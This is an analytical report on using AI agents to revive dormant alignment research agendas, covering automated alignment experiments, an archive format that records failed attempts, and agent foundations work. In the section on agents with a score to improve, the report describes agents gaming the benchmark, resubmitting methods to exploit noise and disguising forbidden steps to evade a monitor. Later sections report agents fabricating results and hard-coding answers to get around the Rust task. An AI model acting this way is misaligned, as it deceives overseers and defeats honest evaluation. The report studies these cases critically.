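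Two questions are a small sample. The reviewers had their own answers in mind and knew that an agent had written the papers. The team also notes that some of its core members are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement will happen soon. Their co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or were stuck on their first interpretation. The instructions required a paper, which may have pushed the agents to write up a negative result. Newer models already exist, including Claude Opus 5, which the team plans to test.

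The agents started with only a question and the public literature, whereas an attempt to revive a dormant agenda might also have its logs, code and abandoned drafts to draw on. No human newcomer got the same question and six days, so the experiment shows how far the agents fell short of experts but not how they compare with the people who would otherwise attempt a revival.

### Agents with a score to improve

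That same summer, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better on a different kind of alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to train small language models out of ten failures, including deception, flattering users by agreeing with them, and complying with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). The agents reduced all ten. Jan Hendrik Kirchner had earlier helped collect the 2022 alignment dataset.

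For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five other agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and a shared forum, chose a method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. A monitor checked the code. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored the result and posted the score on a leaderboard.

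The score combines three to five benchmarks for the same failure. On each benchmark b, it measures how much of the distance to a perfect result the training has covered:

closed(b) = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which falls below the ordinary average when progress is uneven. With fractions of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.57 but the geometric mean is 0.4. If the model does not improve at all on one benchmark, the overall score is zero. A method also fails if it clearly damages the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

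The top method for each failure beat the untrained model in all ten cases on a further benchmark that the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues then chose one of the leading methods for each failure and tested it further. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and did better than no training in almost all of the longer simulated conversations.

The agents training small models could use the score to make several decisions that the agents in the shadow evaluations had made badly. The agents in the shadow evaluations could not tell whether a result was good enough or when to give up on an approach. The AI reviews listed many of the serious faults alongside minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. The agents training small models learned within about an hour whether a method worked better than the last one. For two of the failures, they switched from one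 family of training methods to another once the second scored higher, a kind of change the agents in the shadow evaluations never made. They also did not need to be original. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods were versions of one idea from the literature, and a wider variety of ideas was not associated with better scores.

The two experiments differ in more than the score. The agents that trained small models also worked in teams, began each round in a fresh session with a file of notes, and lost only half an hour when an attempt failed. But these conditions would not have helped them work out what to aim for. People had already used their judgement to pick the failures, select and validate the benchmarks, and decide which side effects to rule out. When Chen and colleagues gave agents only one benchmark to improve, the gains did not carry over to new tests, so someone had to know that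 three different kinds of jailbreak make a better target than one.

A fixed score also gives agents an incentive to cheat. Monitoring caught 39 cases among 1,601 methods. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method so that random variation might raise its score. In others, agents built training data that copied a benchmark's format, or disguised a forbidden step to evade the monitor. The reported results exclude these methods, but a small group reviving an agenda would have to build similar checks.

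### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety for ideas, and gave each up to eight hours to develop one. Every participant had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method scored higher on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

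However, the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents got feedback after every attempt. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check for side effects and scored above zero. Anyone able to run the code once would have noticed such a problem and might have fixed it.

The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, and the top score in a large group is partly due to luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of two points, the highest score would be about five points too high on average. Chen and colleagues raise both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They add that researchers at leading companies might have had better ideas, given more time and stronger incentives.

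In another test, agents began with one of the human ideas in 30 runs and chose their own direction in 30 others. Both groups reached similar scores, so newcomers to a dormant agenda may not need an expert to tell them where to begin if the agenda has a good measure of success. All the agents had read the same survey of human research, though, so they still had human knowledge to draw on. When agents working on sycophancy had no survey, they closed 20.7% of the gap instead of 29.4%. Without the shared forum, where they could read about each other's attempts, they closed 17.1% instead of 23.3%. Each of these percentages comes from a single run, but they suggest that a good archive is worth keeping.

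### Leaving a target behind

A departing researcher could put some of her judgement into a target of this kind. The invented researcher with the bluffing game knew that high accuracy on one game might only mean that her probe had learned to spot a word. An agent told to raise accuracy on that game would be misled in the same way. She could instead leave four games with different wording, score probes by their geometric mean accuracy across the four, and keep a fifth game hidden for a final check. Newcomers and their agents would then benefit from her suspicion even if they didn't share it.

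Such targets take work to build. The PaperBench rubrics took several weeks per paper, even with an author's help. The targets also suit some agendas much better than others, as Thibodeau suspected when he asked which ones agents could speed up. In theoretical work, a proof can sometimes serve as the check, but many alignment questions have neither a proof nor a benchmark.

On those questions, agents may produce research that is convincing but wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that many alignment tasks are too fuzzy for people to supervise well, so automated research could contain systematic errors that neither humans nor agents notice. Readers of that research would then wrongly believe that they had aligned a model. Africa and Nguyen caught the weak reasoning in the agents' papers because they had worked on the same questions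 for months. A newcomer to a dormant agenda would have less to compare a similar paper with. The AI reviewers might help, since they rejected most of the drafts. But Kirgis and colleagues note that both papers deserved rejection, so nobody knows whether these reviewers would have recognised a good one.

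## An archive that keeps the failed attempts

Besides a good target to aim for, newcomers need to know what has already failed, which papers rarely report. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) propose replacing research papers with folders of linked files for AI agents, in which failed experiments have their own entries. They tested whether agents given such a folder could answer questions about the research, reproduce it and improve on it. No human newcomers took part, but the tests give some idea of how useful a record of failures is.

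### What papers leave out

Liu and colleagues describe two ways that papers leave out information about the research they report. Under the "Engineering Tax", a paper gives enough detail to convince a reviewer but often too little to run the experiment. Under the "Storytelling Tax", researchers tell a linear story and omit the failed experiments and rejected hypotheses.

To measure the first cost, they took the 8,921 requirements that experts had written for 23 papers in PaperBench's public release. A language model judged whether the text of each paper specified its requirements, one at a time.

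| Type of requirement | Fully specified | Partly specified | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the code | 37.3% | 54.9% | 7.8% |
| Running the code | 50.5% | 47.9% | 1.6% |
| Analysing the results | 60.6% | 36.9% | 2.6% |
| All | 45.4% | 50.2% | 4.4% |

The most common gap was a missing hyperparameter, a setting such as the learning rate that researchers choose before training. Requirements for obtaining the datasets were the least likely to be fully specified, at only 5.4%.

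The papers are less deficient than the 45.4% suggests, since they left out only 4.4% of the requirements entirely. The model also checked only the papers, although 15 of the 23 have public code that may contain the missing settings. A competent reader can also often fill a gap with a standard choice. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents rewrite the analysis code of 48 social science papers that people had already verified as reproducible. The three best agents got results in the same direction as the originals over 85% of the time, and within the original 95% confidence intervals over 70% of the time. Training a neural network usually involves more settings than a statistical analysis, so agents may do worse on alignment papers.

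For the second cost, Liu and colleagues analysed 24,008 runs by agents on METR's tasks. They focused on RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning tasks. Each task comes with starter code, an automatic scoring program and the score of a reference solution. A run counts as failed if it does not reach that score. Failed runs accounted for 90.2% of the total cost of $63,483.

The main text gives this figure for RE-Bench, but the appendix shows that it covers 228 tasks from three METR collections. On RE-Bench, 73.4% of runs failed, compared with 47.0% and 0.7% in the other two collections, but there is no separate cost figure for RE-Bench. A record of earlier failures would not have saved the whole 90.2%. Hard tasks take longer and agents fail them more often, so much of the money probably went on tasks that the agents could not do even with good notes.

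### A folder with four layers

Liu and colleagues call their format the Agent-Native Research Artifact (ARA). It starts with a summary of about 500 tokens that an agent can use to decide what else to read. The rest has four layers, illustrated here with the invented research agenda on probes that detect deception.

| Layer | What it holds | Constructed example |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Claims, what would refute them, planned experiments and rules of thumb | A probe trained on one game works on others; accuracy near 50% on a new game would refute this |
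| Physical | Code and settings, with the reason for each setting | The training script, and why it reads the middle layers of the network |
| Exploration graph | Questions, decisions, experiments, dead ends and changes of direction, in branching order | The nine days spent on the bluffing game |
| Evidence | Raw results | The probe's accuracy on every game and at every layer |

An ARA links each claim to the experiment that tests it and to the results. Keeping the results in a separate layer lets someone withhold them from an agent checking a claim, so it can't copy the expected numbers. Unlike the usual instruction files for coding agents, an ARA also records why the researchers made their choices.

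An entry for a dead end has to include the hypothesis, how it failed and the lesson. The following example is invented, but it uses the same fields as a real one that Liu and colleagues print from their own paper's archive.

```
id: N31
type: dead_end
title: "Probe trained on the bluffing game does not transfer"
provenance: user
timestamp: "2026-03-18"
hypothesis: >
  A probe trained on one bluffing game also detects
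  deception in other games.
failure_mode: >
  94% correct on the training game, 55% on a second game
  with different wording. Guessing gives 50%.
lesson: >
  The probe may have learned the word "bluff", which the
  instructions contained only for weak hands. Rewriting
  them takes two days. Nobody has tried it.
```

The lesson is the most valuable field and the easiest to get wrong. A model given only the two accuracy figures might write that probes trained on games do not detect deception, and a newcomer would then avoid an experiment that nobody had finished. Agents can also give up too early, as those in the shadow evaluations did, and recording their verdicts as dead ends would mislead the next agent.

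The review tool that comes with the format could make this worse. Liu and colleagues tested it by planting errors in 23 archives. One type of error was a claim in favour of an approach that the archive lists as a dead end, and the tool caught all 23 cases. This check helps keep an archive consistent, but someone reviving an agenda may have good reason to reopen a dead end. They would need to change the old entry first, or the tool would flag the new claim as a critical fault.

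### Recording during the work and converting afterwards

Few researchers would fill in such files by hand. Liu and colleagues note that earlier efforts to preserve failures, such as journals for negative results, struggled because documentation was extra work that nobody rewarded. Their solution is the Live Research Manager, a set of written instructions for the coding agent that a researcher already uses.

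The tool doesn't interrupt the researcher during a session. When the session ends, the agent rereads the conversation, the code changes and the results, and files each important event under a type such as decision, experiment or dead end. It also records whether the researcher stated the idea, the agent suggested it, the agent carried it out, or the researcher revised the agent's suggestion. An agent's suggestion stays labeled as a suggestion until the researcher confirms it.

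Observations that don't yet fit anywhere stay in a holding area until the researcher seems to regard the matter as settled. She may say so, comment on the result of an experiment that answers the question, or write code that depends on the answer. The agent also treats a matter as settled if she has spent five turns on another topic and left no question open. This rule is risky because researchers also stop mentioning an experiment when a deadline arrives. Under it, the agent could have filed the unfinished bluffing-game experiment as settled.

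The tool can only record what passes through a session with an agent, so it will miss an argument at a whiteboard. It also lacks fine-grained control over who can read the exploration graph. Alignment researchers would need such control if their failed attempts included methods that successfully bypass a safety measure.

Liu and colleagues did not test the recorder against other ways of keeping notes. They used it on their own paper, where it logged 38 sessions in about six weeks. The archives in their three tests came from a second tool, the ARA Compiler, which converts existing material. It accepts any mix of papers, code, expert rubrics and logs of experiments. The conversion has four steps:

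1. Strip out the narrative and keep the facts.
2. List the claims and link each one to an experiment.
3. Add the code and settings, and compare them with the claims to find tricks that the paper leaves out.
4. Reconstruct the history of the project, including its dead ends.

A program then checks the structure and sends errors back for correction. None of the 30 archives passed on the first attempt, but all passed within three rounds.

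The last step is doubtful when a paper is the only source. The check requires at least eight entries in the history, including at least one dead end. Another rule forbids the model from inventing anything, so it cannot pass honestly if the paper mentions no failures. The instructions suggest looking for dead ends in alternatives the authors rejected and in ablations (experiments that remove one part of a method to see whether it matters), but these are the failures the authors chose to publish.

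### Answering questions and reproducing results

In the first test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 450 questions about the 23 papers and the seven RE-Bench tasks, and a stronger model marked the answers. For each question, one copy of Sonnet had the ARA and another had the conventional material, which for the papers was the PDF and any public code. The RE-Bench tasks have no papers, so a model wrote one for each, describing the reference solution.

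| Type of question | Number | With the ARA | With conventional material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in the paper (PaperBench) | 230 | 96.7% | 89.8% |
| Stated in the paper (RE-Bench) | 70 | 92.1% | 51.4% |
| Settings and other details (PaperBench) | 115 | 92.6% | 67.8% |
| Failed attempts (RE-Bench) | 35 | 81.4% | 15.7% |
| All | 450 | 93.7% | 72.4% |

The two sides did not have the same information. Liu and colleagues used PaperBench's expert rubrics to help build the ARAs for the papers, and METR's transcripts of earlier runs to help build those for RE-Bench. The conventional material included neither, so it lacked most of the answers about failed attempts. The 81.4% still shows that an agent can usually find a failure that somebody has recorded.

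The first row gives the best estimate of what the format itself contributes, because the published papers contained the answers to those questions. The gain there was 6.9 percentage points, and the model with the ARA used 12% fewer tokens. A cleaner test would provide the rubrics and transcripts as ordinary files to a third copy of the model, but Liu and colleagues did not run one.

They did learn that adding material can hurt. According to a dead end in their archive, a richer version of the ARAs made agents worse at answering questions about failures. Cutting the code folders to less than half their size left accuracy at 57.5%. They concluded that even about 200 extra lines in the code folder can keep an agent from finding the failures. The archive of an old agenda probably contains far more irrelevant text than that.

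The second test asked agents to reproduce results from 15 of the papers, with ten tasks per paper. The agent with the ARA had neither the PDF nor the original repository. Harder tasks count for more in the score:

success rate = Σ (weight × points earned) / Σ (weight × points available)

The weights are 1 for easy tasks, 2 for medium ones and 3 for hard ones. An agent that earned 9 of 10 points on easy tasks, 6 of 10 on medium ones and 3 of 10 on hard ones would score (9 + 12 + 9) / (10 + 20 + 30), or 50%. The agents scored 64.4% with the ARA and 57.4% without it, and the gap was widest on the hard tasks.

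This comparison has a more serious flaw than the first. The rubrics that Liu and colleagues used to build the ARAs also supplied the criteria for marking the reproductions, so the agent with the ARA was in effect working from notes based partly on the marking scheme. A newcomer to a dormant agenda will have no such document unless one of the original researchers writes it.

The advantage is also less certain than it looks. Liu and colleagues say that the ARA won on eight papers, lost on two and roughly tied on five, but in their table it trails on five. On one of these, it leads by about six points in the text but trails by about six in the table. Across the 15 papers in the table, the ARA averages 61.6%, against 56.0% for the baseline. Liu and colleagues report a p-value of 0.028, meaning that a gap this large would be unlikely if the material had no effect. The same test on the scores in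 the table gives about 0.12, so the gap could well be due to chance.

One of the largest gains was on the alignment paper about DPO and toxic output, where the agent scored 76.2% with the ARA and 55.0% without it. However, the agent without the ARA failed to finish training and made up some of its results, so part of the gap may come from one bad run. The agent also made up results in one other run without an ARA and in one run with it.

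Liu and colleagues appear to have improved some archives after seeing how agents did with them, according to the project log. For one paper, an agent completed one of ten tasks when the ARA contained pseudocode, and all ten once it contained real code. Fixing an archive this way is sensible in practice, but it inflates the results of a test on the same tasks.

### Building on earlier attempts

The third test is the most relevant to a revival, because the agents had to improve on existing work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had up to eight hours and $50 for each of five RE-Bench tasks. It always started with the reference solution and its code, plus either the model-written paper or the ARA, which also contained the failures of earlier agents. To stop the agents from copying a winning answer, Liu and colleagues removed all earlier attempts that had beaten the reference solution.

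| Task | Which agent finished ahead |
|---|---|
| Speed up a running-sum calculation on a graphics processor | The one without the record of failures |
| Train a language model without some of the usual building blocks | The one without the record |
| Repair GPT-2 XL, an older language model, after someone has scrambled its table of word vectors | The one with the record |
| Train GPT-2 XL to give better answers in a chat | The one with the record |
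| Write a program that gets GPT-3.5 Turbo to solve 165 programming problems in the language Rust | The one with the record |

Liu and colleagues report that the agent with the record made a useful first move sooner on all five tasks. The difference was clearest on the Rust task, where an earlier agent had written solutions to some of the problems itself and had its program return them whenever it recognised a problem. That attempt scored below the reference, but the record listed the approach as promising and changing the prompts as unproductive. The agent with the record adopted the approach within ten minutes and had solved 78 problems after four and a half hours. The other agent spent over six hours mostly on prompts before it found the same approach, and reached 68.

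Good notes thus saved the agent several hours and let it start from an earlier failed attempt. But they also passed on a shortcut that largely avoids the task, since the point was to get GPT-3.5 Turbo to write the solutions.

The early lead is harder to see on the repair task, where the two agents had almost identical scores after three hours (0.246 and 0.250, lower is better). The record helped later. After 19 minutes, the agent without it had tried to work out the scrambled order directly and failed, and it tried again more than five hours later. The other agent had read that such methods fail and never tried them.

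A warning does not always work, though. On the chat task, the model that judged pairs of answers sometimes preferred one that was empty or contained only punctuation. The record included advice to remove such answers before training. The agent with the record still ran into the problem, and its score fell from about 0.6 to 0.126 before recovering.

On the other two tasks, the record seems to have narrowed the agent's search. In the running-sum task, the agent without the record noticed that the input numbers were small enough to store in eight bits each, which greatly reduced the amount of data to move and put that agent in the lead. The record did not mention this idea, and the agent using the record considered it once but never tried it. In the task with restricted building blocks, the agent with the record tried several designs that the record recommended, but none beat the simplest one.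 The agent without the record spent the full eight hours improving a single design.

Liu and colleagues repeated these two tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model, and this time the record helped. With the record, the model scored 0.27 on the running sum, compared with 0.64 without it, and 0.73 on the restricted model, compared with 1.03 (lower is better). They conclude that a record helps most when it contains ideas the agent would not have found alone, and that it can hold back a stronger agent.

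This explanation is plausible but rests on one run per condition, so a few lucky decisions could have produced the same pattern. The main comparison also leaves out a sixth task, predicting how performance changes with scale. The project's log shows that the agent without the ARA did better on this task, scoring 0.806 against 0.644. Liu and colleagues excluded it because the earlier runs contained few failures worth recording. That is a reasonable argument, but readers can weigh it only because the log kept the result.

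Liu and colleagues suggest marking each entry with the kind of model it came from, so that old advice doesn't mislead newer models. An alignment archive would need similar labels for experiments run by people. If a method failed in 2022 on a small model after two days' work, the entry should give the year, the model's size and the time spent. A newcomer with a much larger model could then decide whether the failure still applies.

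### Uptake since April 2026

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of these tests or an alignment agenda in this format, but other researchers have taken up the idea. *XScientist* (2026) describes a system for long-running research by agents that exports its work as an ARA, including bugs, discarded branches and repairs. It argues that an agent shown only the final success cannot tell whether somebody changed the measure midway or quietly dropped a comparison. The system's folders start from different files than those of Liu and colleagues, so a tool made for one version may not read the other.

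*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2026) considers markets where agents and human scientists would trade research resources. The proposal covers the economic value of negative results. Payment for negative results would give researchers a reason to publish them, which automatic recording alone does not.

Agents are also producing large archives. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies. The manuscripts, code, data, reviews and chat logs are public. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), a Russian news report on the experiment, says that failed experiments and refuted hypotheses counted as much as positive results. It adds that the agents often chose familiar topics and small variations on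 existing tests, so their archive may not contain much good judgement about what to study. But researchers could use it to make the comparison that is still missing, by picking a line of work and giving some newcomers only the finished studies and others the full record, in the same format.

### Agendas that have already stopped

Liu and colleagues state that the converter can only represent what its sources contain, which is the most important limit for a dormant agenda. If a paper leaves out an experiment or a setting and no other source has it, no extraction method can recover it. The recorder solves this problem only for people who use it before the agenda stops.

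Conversion may still save newcomers some reading. But if an agenda left only papers, the realistic benefit is closer to the 6.9-point gain on questions the papers already answer than to the 65.7-point gain on questions about failed attempts. The larger gain depended on METR having kept full transcripts of what its agents tried, and few people who worked on an alignment agenda before coding agents became common will have such complete records.

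Researchers may already have parts of such an archive. A code repository keeps old versions and sometimes abandoned branches, experiment-tracking software stores runs that never reached a paper, and forum comments mention things that didn't work. The converter accepts such material, so anyone closing down an agenda should save it even if it is messy. These sources usually show what happened but not why, so it would make sense to convert the archive first and then use an interview to ask about the failed attempts that have no stated reason.

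The format is also built for research that consists mainly of computer experiments. Liu and colleagues have tested it only on machine learning, and they say it is an open question whether it would suit theoretical work, which produces little code to store.

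## Restarting theoretical work: agent foundations

Theoretical agendas leave so little code that a language model trying to revive one has almost nothing to rerun. Agent foundations is probably the extreme case in alignment. Its researchers use mathematics and philosophy to work out what an agent is, including what it means for a system to have goals or to reason about a world that contains it. They hope to learn which designs can never be safe and what a safe design would need.

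Few people work on agent foundations. The 2025 survey's entry on the agenda, which somebody pasted into the forum thread *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* (2026), lists eight names and ten recent outputs. Cole Wyeth, who is not among the eight, wrote or co-wrote four of the ten.

Vanessa Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) describes a problem in the field that needs hardly any mathematics. The paper sets out her programme for a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. She starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate, gives simpler ones more weight, updates on what it observes and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it, but it is defined precisely enough for theorists to reason about.

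Suppose that such an agent stands in a corridor with two doors. Behind one is a room that pays 1 point a day for ever, and behind the other a room that pays nothing. Learning theorists measure an agent's regret, the number of points it loses compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start. If the doors stay open, an agent that picks the wrong room can switch the next day, so its regret never exceeds 1 point. Over 1,000 days that is at most 0.001 points a day. If the doors lock, an agent that chooses at random loses everything half the time, so after T days

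expected regret = T/2

After 1,000 days this comes to 500 points, or half a point a day, and that rate never falls. A better learning method would not help, because the agent gets no information before the door closes.

Theorists call the bad room a trap. Many results in reinforcement learning assume that there are no traps, although the real world has them. Kosoy thinks the fault lies in the usual definition of successful learning, not in the agent. A solution therefore has to begin with a better definition, and whoever proposes one must know what it is for. An experiment would not settle which definition is right. Some people in the field find it hard to imagine any experiment that would bear on their work, and critics answer that a theory that no experiment tests can be consistent and still describe nothing real. Either way, newcomers have no score to improve, unlike the agents that trained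 bad behaviors out of small models.

### Three eras at MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley did much of the early work on agent foundations. In late 2021, the alignment researcher John Wentworth published his research plan on LessWrong. He wanted to understand agents in general, from bacteria to markets, and thought he could move faster than MIRI because MIRI had been asking slightly the wrong questions.

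Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, disagreed in the comments. He divided the institute's work on agent foundations into three eras, which he named after Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001 to 2013), Benya Fallenstein (2014 to 2016) and himself (from 2017). The people changed almost completely from one era to the next, he wrote, but they all aimed at roughly the same thing, as did Wentworth. He thought people who think hard about the problem converge on agency because it is a natural topic, not because one group passed the direction on to the next.

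This is less encouraging for anyone reviving an agenda than it sounds, because the newcomers joined the same institute, which presumably chose people who liked its questions, and they could read what their predecessors had written. Selective hiring and reading would have produced the same pattern. Wentworth is not an independent case either, since he knew MIRI's work well enough to criticise it in detail. Someone reaching the same questions without having read any of that work would be better evidence.

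Wentworth replied that a vision of a general theory was present in every era, but that working it out was not the main goal for most of MIRI's history. Yudkowsky's early essays were mostly about how people can think better. MIRI's researchers later studied the problem of tiling agents, in which an agent makes copies of itself, and set it up as a proof system that has to prove things about its successor. To Wentworth, an agent that copies itself is the obvious starting point for a model of evolution. The next steps would be to let the copies differ slightly and then compare the model with real organisms. He added that nobody who wanted to understand an *E. coli* bacterium would begin, as MIRI had, with decision theories built on formal proofs.

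Garrabrant conceded that MIRI had perhaps concentrated on agents that reason about themselves, and wrote that its focus had moved from self-reference to agents embedded in their world, and then to abstraction. As a rough estimate of the overlap with Wentworth's work, he wrote that Wentworth should take MIRI's lack of progress at least as seriously as if it had pursued his exact target for half as long. Garrabrant estimated that about four researchers at MIRI had publicly worked on agent foundations at any time over the previous decade. Their 40 researcher-years would then count as 20, which he did not consider a large setback for Wentworth's hopes.

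The archive may have caused part of this disagreement. Garrabrant said that ideas at MIRI tended to become more about AI as they were written up as papers. He believed that *Embedded Agency*, which he wrote with Abram Demski, had not mentioned AI before a colleague helped edit it. Wentworth drew his conclusion about MIRI's goals largely from its published work, and a model that has read only those papers would probably draw the same one. Garrabrant's correction exists in writing because he happened to leave a comment.

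The two views lead to different plans for a revival. If Garrabrant is right, capable newcomers will arrive at the old questions anyway, and they need the archive mainly to avoid repeating failed attempts. If Wentworth is right, the way a group first sets up a problem can lead it to develop mathematics that suits only that setup, and newcomers who start from the papers will do the same. They might do better to take the question and ignore the method, which is close to Naur's advice to discard a dead program. In that case, a model that faithfully imitated the old researchers would hinder them.

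Even on Garrabrant's account, sharing a direction does not amount to reviving the work. Both men assumed that MIRI had made little progress, and people can return to the same question three times without getting any further.

### The reasons that stayed out of the papers

Kosoy first described her agenda in 2018. Most of what she and others wrote about it afterwards was technical, and readers could not see the point of the mathematics. She wrote the 2023 report partly because she kept having to explain the agenda's motivation in private conversations.

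Her knowledge was relational in Collins's sense, since she could state it whenever somebody asked. She also learned from the repeated questions what was missing, which an expert usually cannot see alone. Anyone preparing an exit interview could start with the questions newcomers have already asked the researcher by email or chat.

The report addresses two misunderstandings in particular. People often equated the whole agenda with infra-Bayesianism, which is only one part of it. They also asked how each small problem related to alignment. Kosoy answers that any basic question about agency is relevant, because an AI without the ability being studied is probably too weak to protect humanity, and one that has it for reasons nobody understands is probably misaligned.

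This answer gives a newcomer the scope of the agenda in two sentences, which no theorem in the agenda's papers would have done. But that scope covers nearly every question about agents, and the answer doesn't rank them. A newcomer would still have to learn which ones Kosoy would work on first. The report's list of research directions helps with that.

Kosoy also wrote because she thinks more people could contribute to her agenda. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, had argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that adding people to an existing programme achieves little. Kosoy thinks hers is an exception because it contains many well-defined problems that people can work on in parallel. The same property should make an agenda easier to revive, since a programme that cannot absorb new people while its founders are there to help is unlikely to do so after they leave.

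MIRI has left some of its research unpublished on purpose. In 2018 it announced that it would keep most of its new research private by default, partly because it feared that publication could speed up the development of dangerous AI. One outside critic has since complained that, in some areas, nobody knows what MIRI tried or why it failed. Yudkowsky had pointed to some papers on corrigibility (getting an AI to accept correction) as failures, but the critic knew of no detailed account of what went wrong with MIRI's approaches. Without one, other researchers would either repeat the mistakes or take MIRI's verdict on trust.

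A model reading the public archive is in the same position. It can learn that corrigibility proved hard, but not which attempt failed at which step. Better interview questions would not help much either, because the researchers are withholding these details knowingly, and someone at MIRI would have to decide to release them.

Newer groups publish more freely. AIXI Labs, a London non-profit that announced itself in July 2026, compares its long-term aims with MIRI's historical mission but is more optimistic about open publication. It expects superintelligence to arrive before its theoretical work could speed up AI development. Its founder, Wyeth, has written that most of his work now appears online in unpolished form long before formal publication. He expects to change his mind while writing a forum post, and often again in the discussion that follows. The posts and replies record these changes,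 which a finished paper would leave out.

### What theorists get from models

The fullest answer to the 2026 LessWrong question *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* came from a researcher who works with David Lorell. Lorell tries to hand a task to a language model at least once a day on average. The pair found the models most useful as "Google Search Plus Plus", for finding established facts. Occasionally a model combined a few such facts into a technically dense but conceptually simple proof. On anything novel, the models were almost always useless and produced sentences that sounded relevant but made no sense.

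A later reply was more positive about code. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had begun to speed up the team's programming dramatically, though its taste was mediocre and it needed supervision on research problems. When another user asked whether the newer models Fable and Sol had changed anything for novel theory, the answer was that it was too early to tell, though both were clearly better at things earlier models already did fairly well.

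These are one team's impressions, but they are mildly encouraging for a revival because newcomers spend much of their time looking for things others already know. A theorist who remembers that an old lemma settles the question can save a newcomer weeks, and a model with access to the literature can apparently do some of this. But a newcomer, unlike Lorell and his colleague, may not notice when the model's sentences stop making sense.

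### A proof credited to GPT-5.6 Sol

A result from the summer of 2026 suggests that the newer models can do more. It comes from AIXI Labs' research programme, which is itself a kind of revival. The lab works on algorithmic information theory, the study of how much information it takes to describe an object, and claims that academia has largely abandoned the subject in recent decades. The old knowledge did not have to come from documents alone, because the core team of three that AIXI Labs lists includes Hutter, who devised AIXI and advised Wyeth's doctoral research. This matches Naur's expectation that a new team would nearly always include people who knew the old theory.

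The result concerns two ways of measuring simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. Alternatively, one can feed a computer a program made of coin flips and ask for the probability m(x) that it prints x. By a classical result called the coding theorem, the two measures agree up to a constant that does not depend on x:

K(x) = −log₂ m(x) + O(1)

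The easy half of the theorem is that a string with a short program must have a high probability. If the shortest program has 10 bits, coin flips will produce it once in 1,024 tries on average, so m(x) is at least 1/1,024. The surprising half is that a string printed by many long programs must also have a short one. If a string had no program shorter than 20 bits but 1,024 programs of exactly 20 bits, those programs together would also give it a probability of 1/1,024. The theorem rules out large gaps of this kind between a string's probability and the length of its shortest program.

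In *Stopping time complexity*, Shen (2017) asks how much information a machine that reads a tape one symbol at a time needs to stop exactly when it has read x. He credits this quantity to Vovk and Pavlovic. It can be far smaller than K(x). For example, printing a million random bits takes a program of about a million bits, but a machine that only has to stop after reading them can count to 1,000,000, a number that fits into 20 bits. Andreev, Posobin and Shen (2018) developed the idea further in *Plain Stopping Time and Conditional Complexities Revisited*.

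A machine may also flip coins to decide when to stop, which gives every string some probability of being the stopping point. *Failure of the coding theorem for randomized stopping machines* (2026) reports that the coding theorem fails here, because some strings are more likely stopping points than the length of even their shortest stopping rule would suggest. The converse still holds, since a short rule makes its stopping point likely.

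The question arose from Golden Handcuffs, a safety agenda of Aram Ebtekar and Michael Cohen. Their agent hands control to a mentor in certain situations, which is one way of coping with traps. They aim to guarantee that the agent will never trigger a simple event before the mentor would. For instance, it will not drop an anvil on its own head unless the mentor does so first. The guarantee covers only simple events, so it depends on how one measures simplicity. If two natural measures disagree, a guarantee proved for one may not hold for the other.

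The post's credits are unusually detailed:

| Part of the work | Credited to |
|---|---|
| Formulating the problem | Cole Wyeth |
| Proof of the main theorem | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Sketch of one proof in the appendix | Cole Wyeth |
| The rest of the appendix proofs | GPT-6 Astra |
| First draft of the text | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra |
| Editing and rewriting | Mikhail Mironov |
| Discussions | Aram Ebtekar and Cole Wyeth |

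Mironov worked on the result as a summer fellow of PIBBSS, a programme that brings researchers from other fields into AI safety.

The credits don't list anyone who checked the main proof. Mironov rewrote the text and two specialists discussed the work with him, so they would probably have noticed an obvious error, but this is weaker assurance than a referee's report or a machine check. In his newsletter, Jack Clark describes a more rigorously checked result. An AI system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in theoretical computer science, and the final version was verified in Lean, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the previous ones. Newcomers who want to build on the stopping result would be wise to have its proof checked first, in Lean or by a specialist.

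### Whether finding the question is still the bottleneck

Some months before the proof appeared, David Africa, who later rejected an agent's paper on model personality, predicted which parts of such work AI would take over in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026). He expects automation to come soonest where the task is well specified, the output is easy to check, feedback is quick, training data is plentiful, and the work draws on few fields. He uses these criteria to sort alignment research into four kinds.

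| Kind of work | One of Africa's examples | His forecast in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a specified task | Proving a lemma when the strategy is clear | Nearly full automation in 6 to 12 months, perhaps 6 to 12 months later for theory |
| Open-ended technical work in one field | Finding a new proof strategy | Continued progress, probably slower in theory |
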